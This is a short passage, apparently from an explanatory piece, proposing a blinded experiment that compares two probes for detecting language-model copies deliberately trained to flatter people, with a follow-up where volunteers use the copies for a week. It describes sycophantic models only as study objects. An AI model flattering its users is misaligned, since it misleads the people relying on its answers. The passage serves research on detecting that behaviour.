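An experiment could compare the two kinds of probe more fairly than any of these studies did. Researchers would train some copies of a model to flatter people to different degrees and leave other copies unchanged. Other researchers, who didn't know which copies were which, would rank them twice, first by how much praise they added to paraphrases and then by how much praise they included in answers to open-ended requests. Because the training is known, the researchers could count how many flattering copies each probe identified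 and how many unchanged copies it wrongly flagged. Volunteers could then use the copies for their own work for a week, to test which ranking better predicted the flattery they received.
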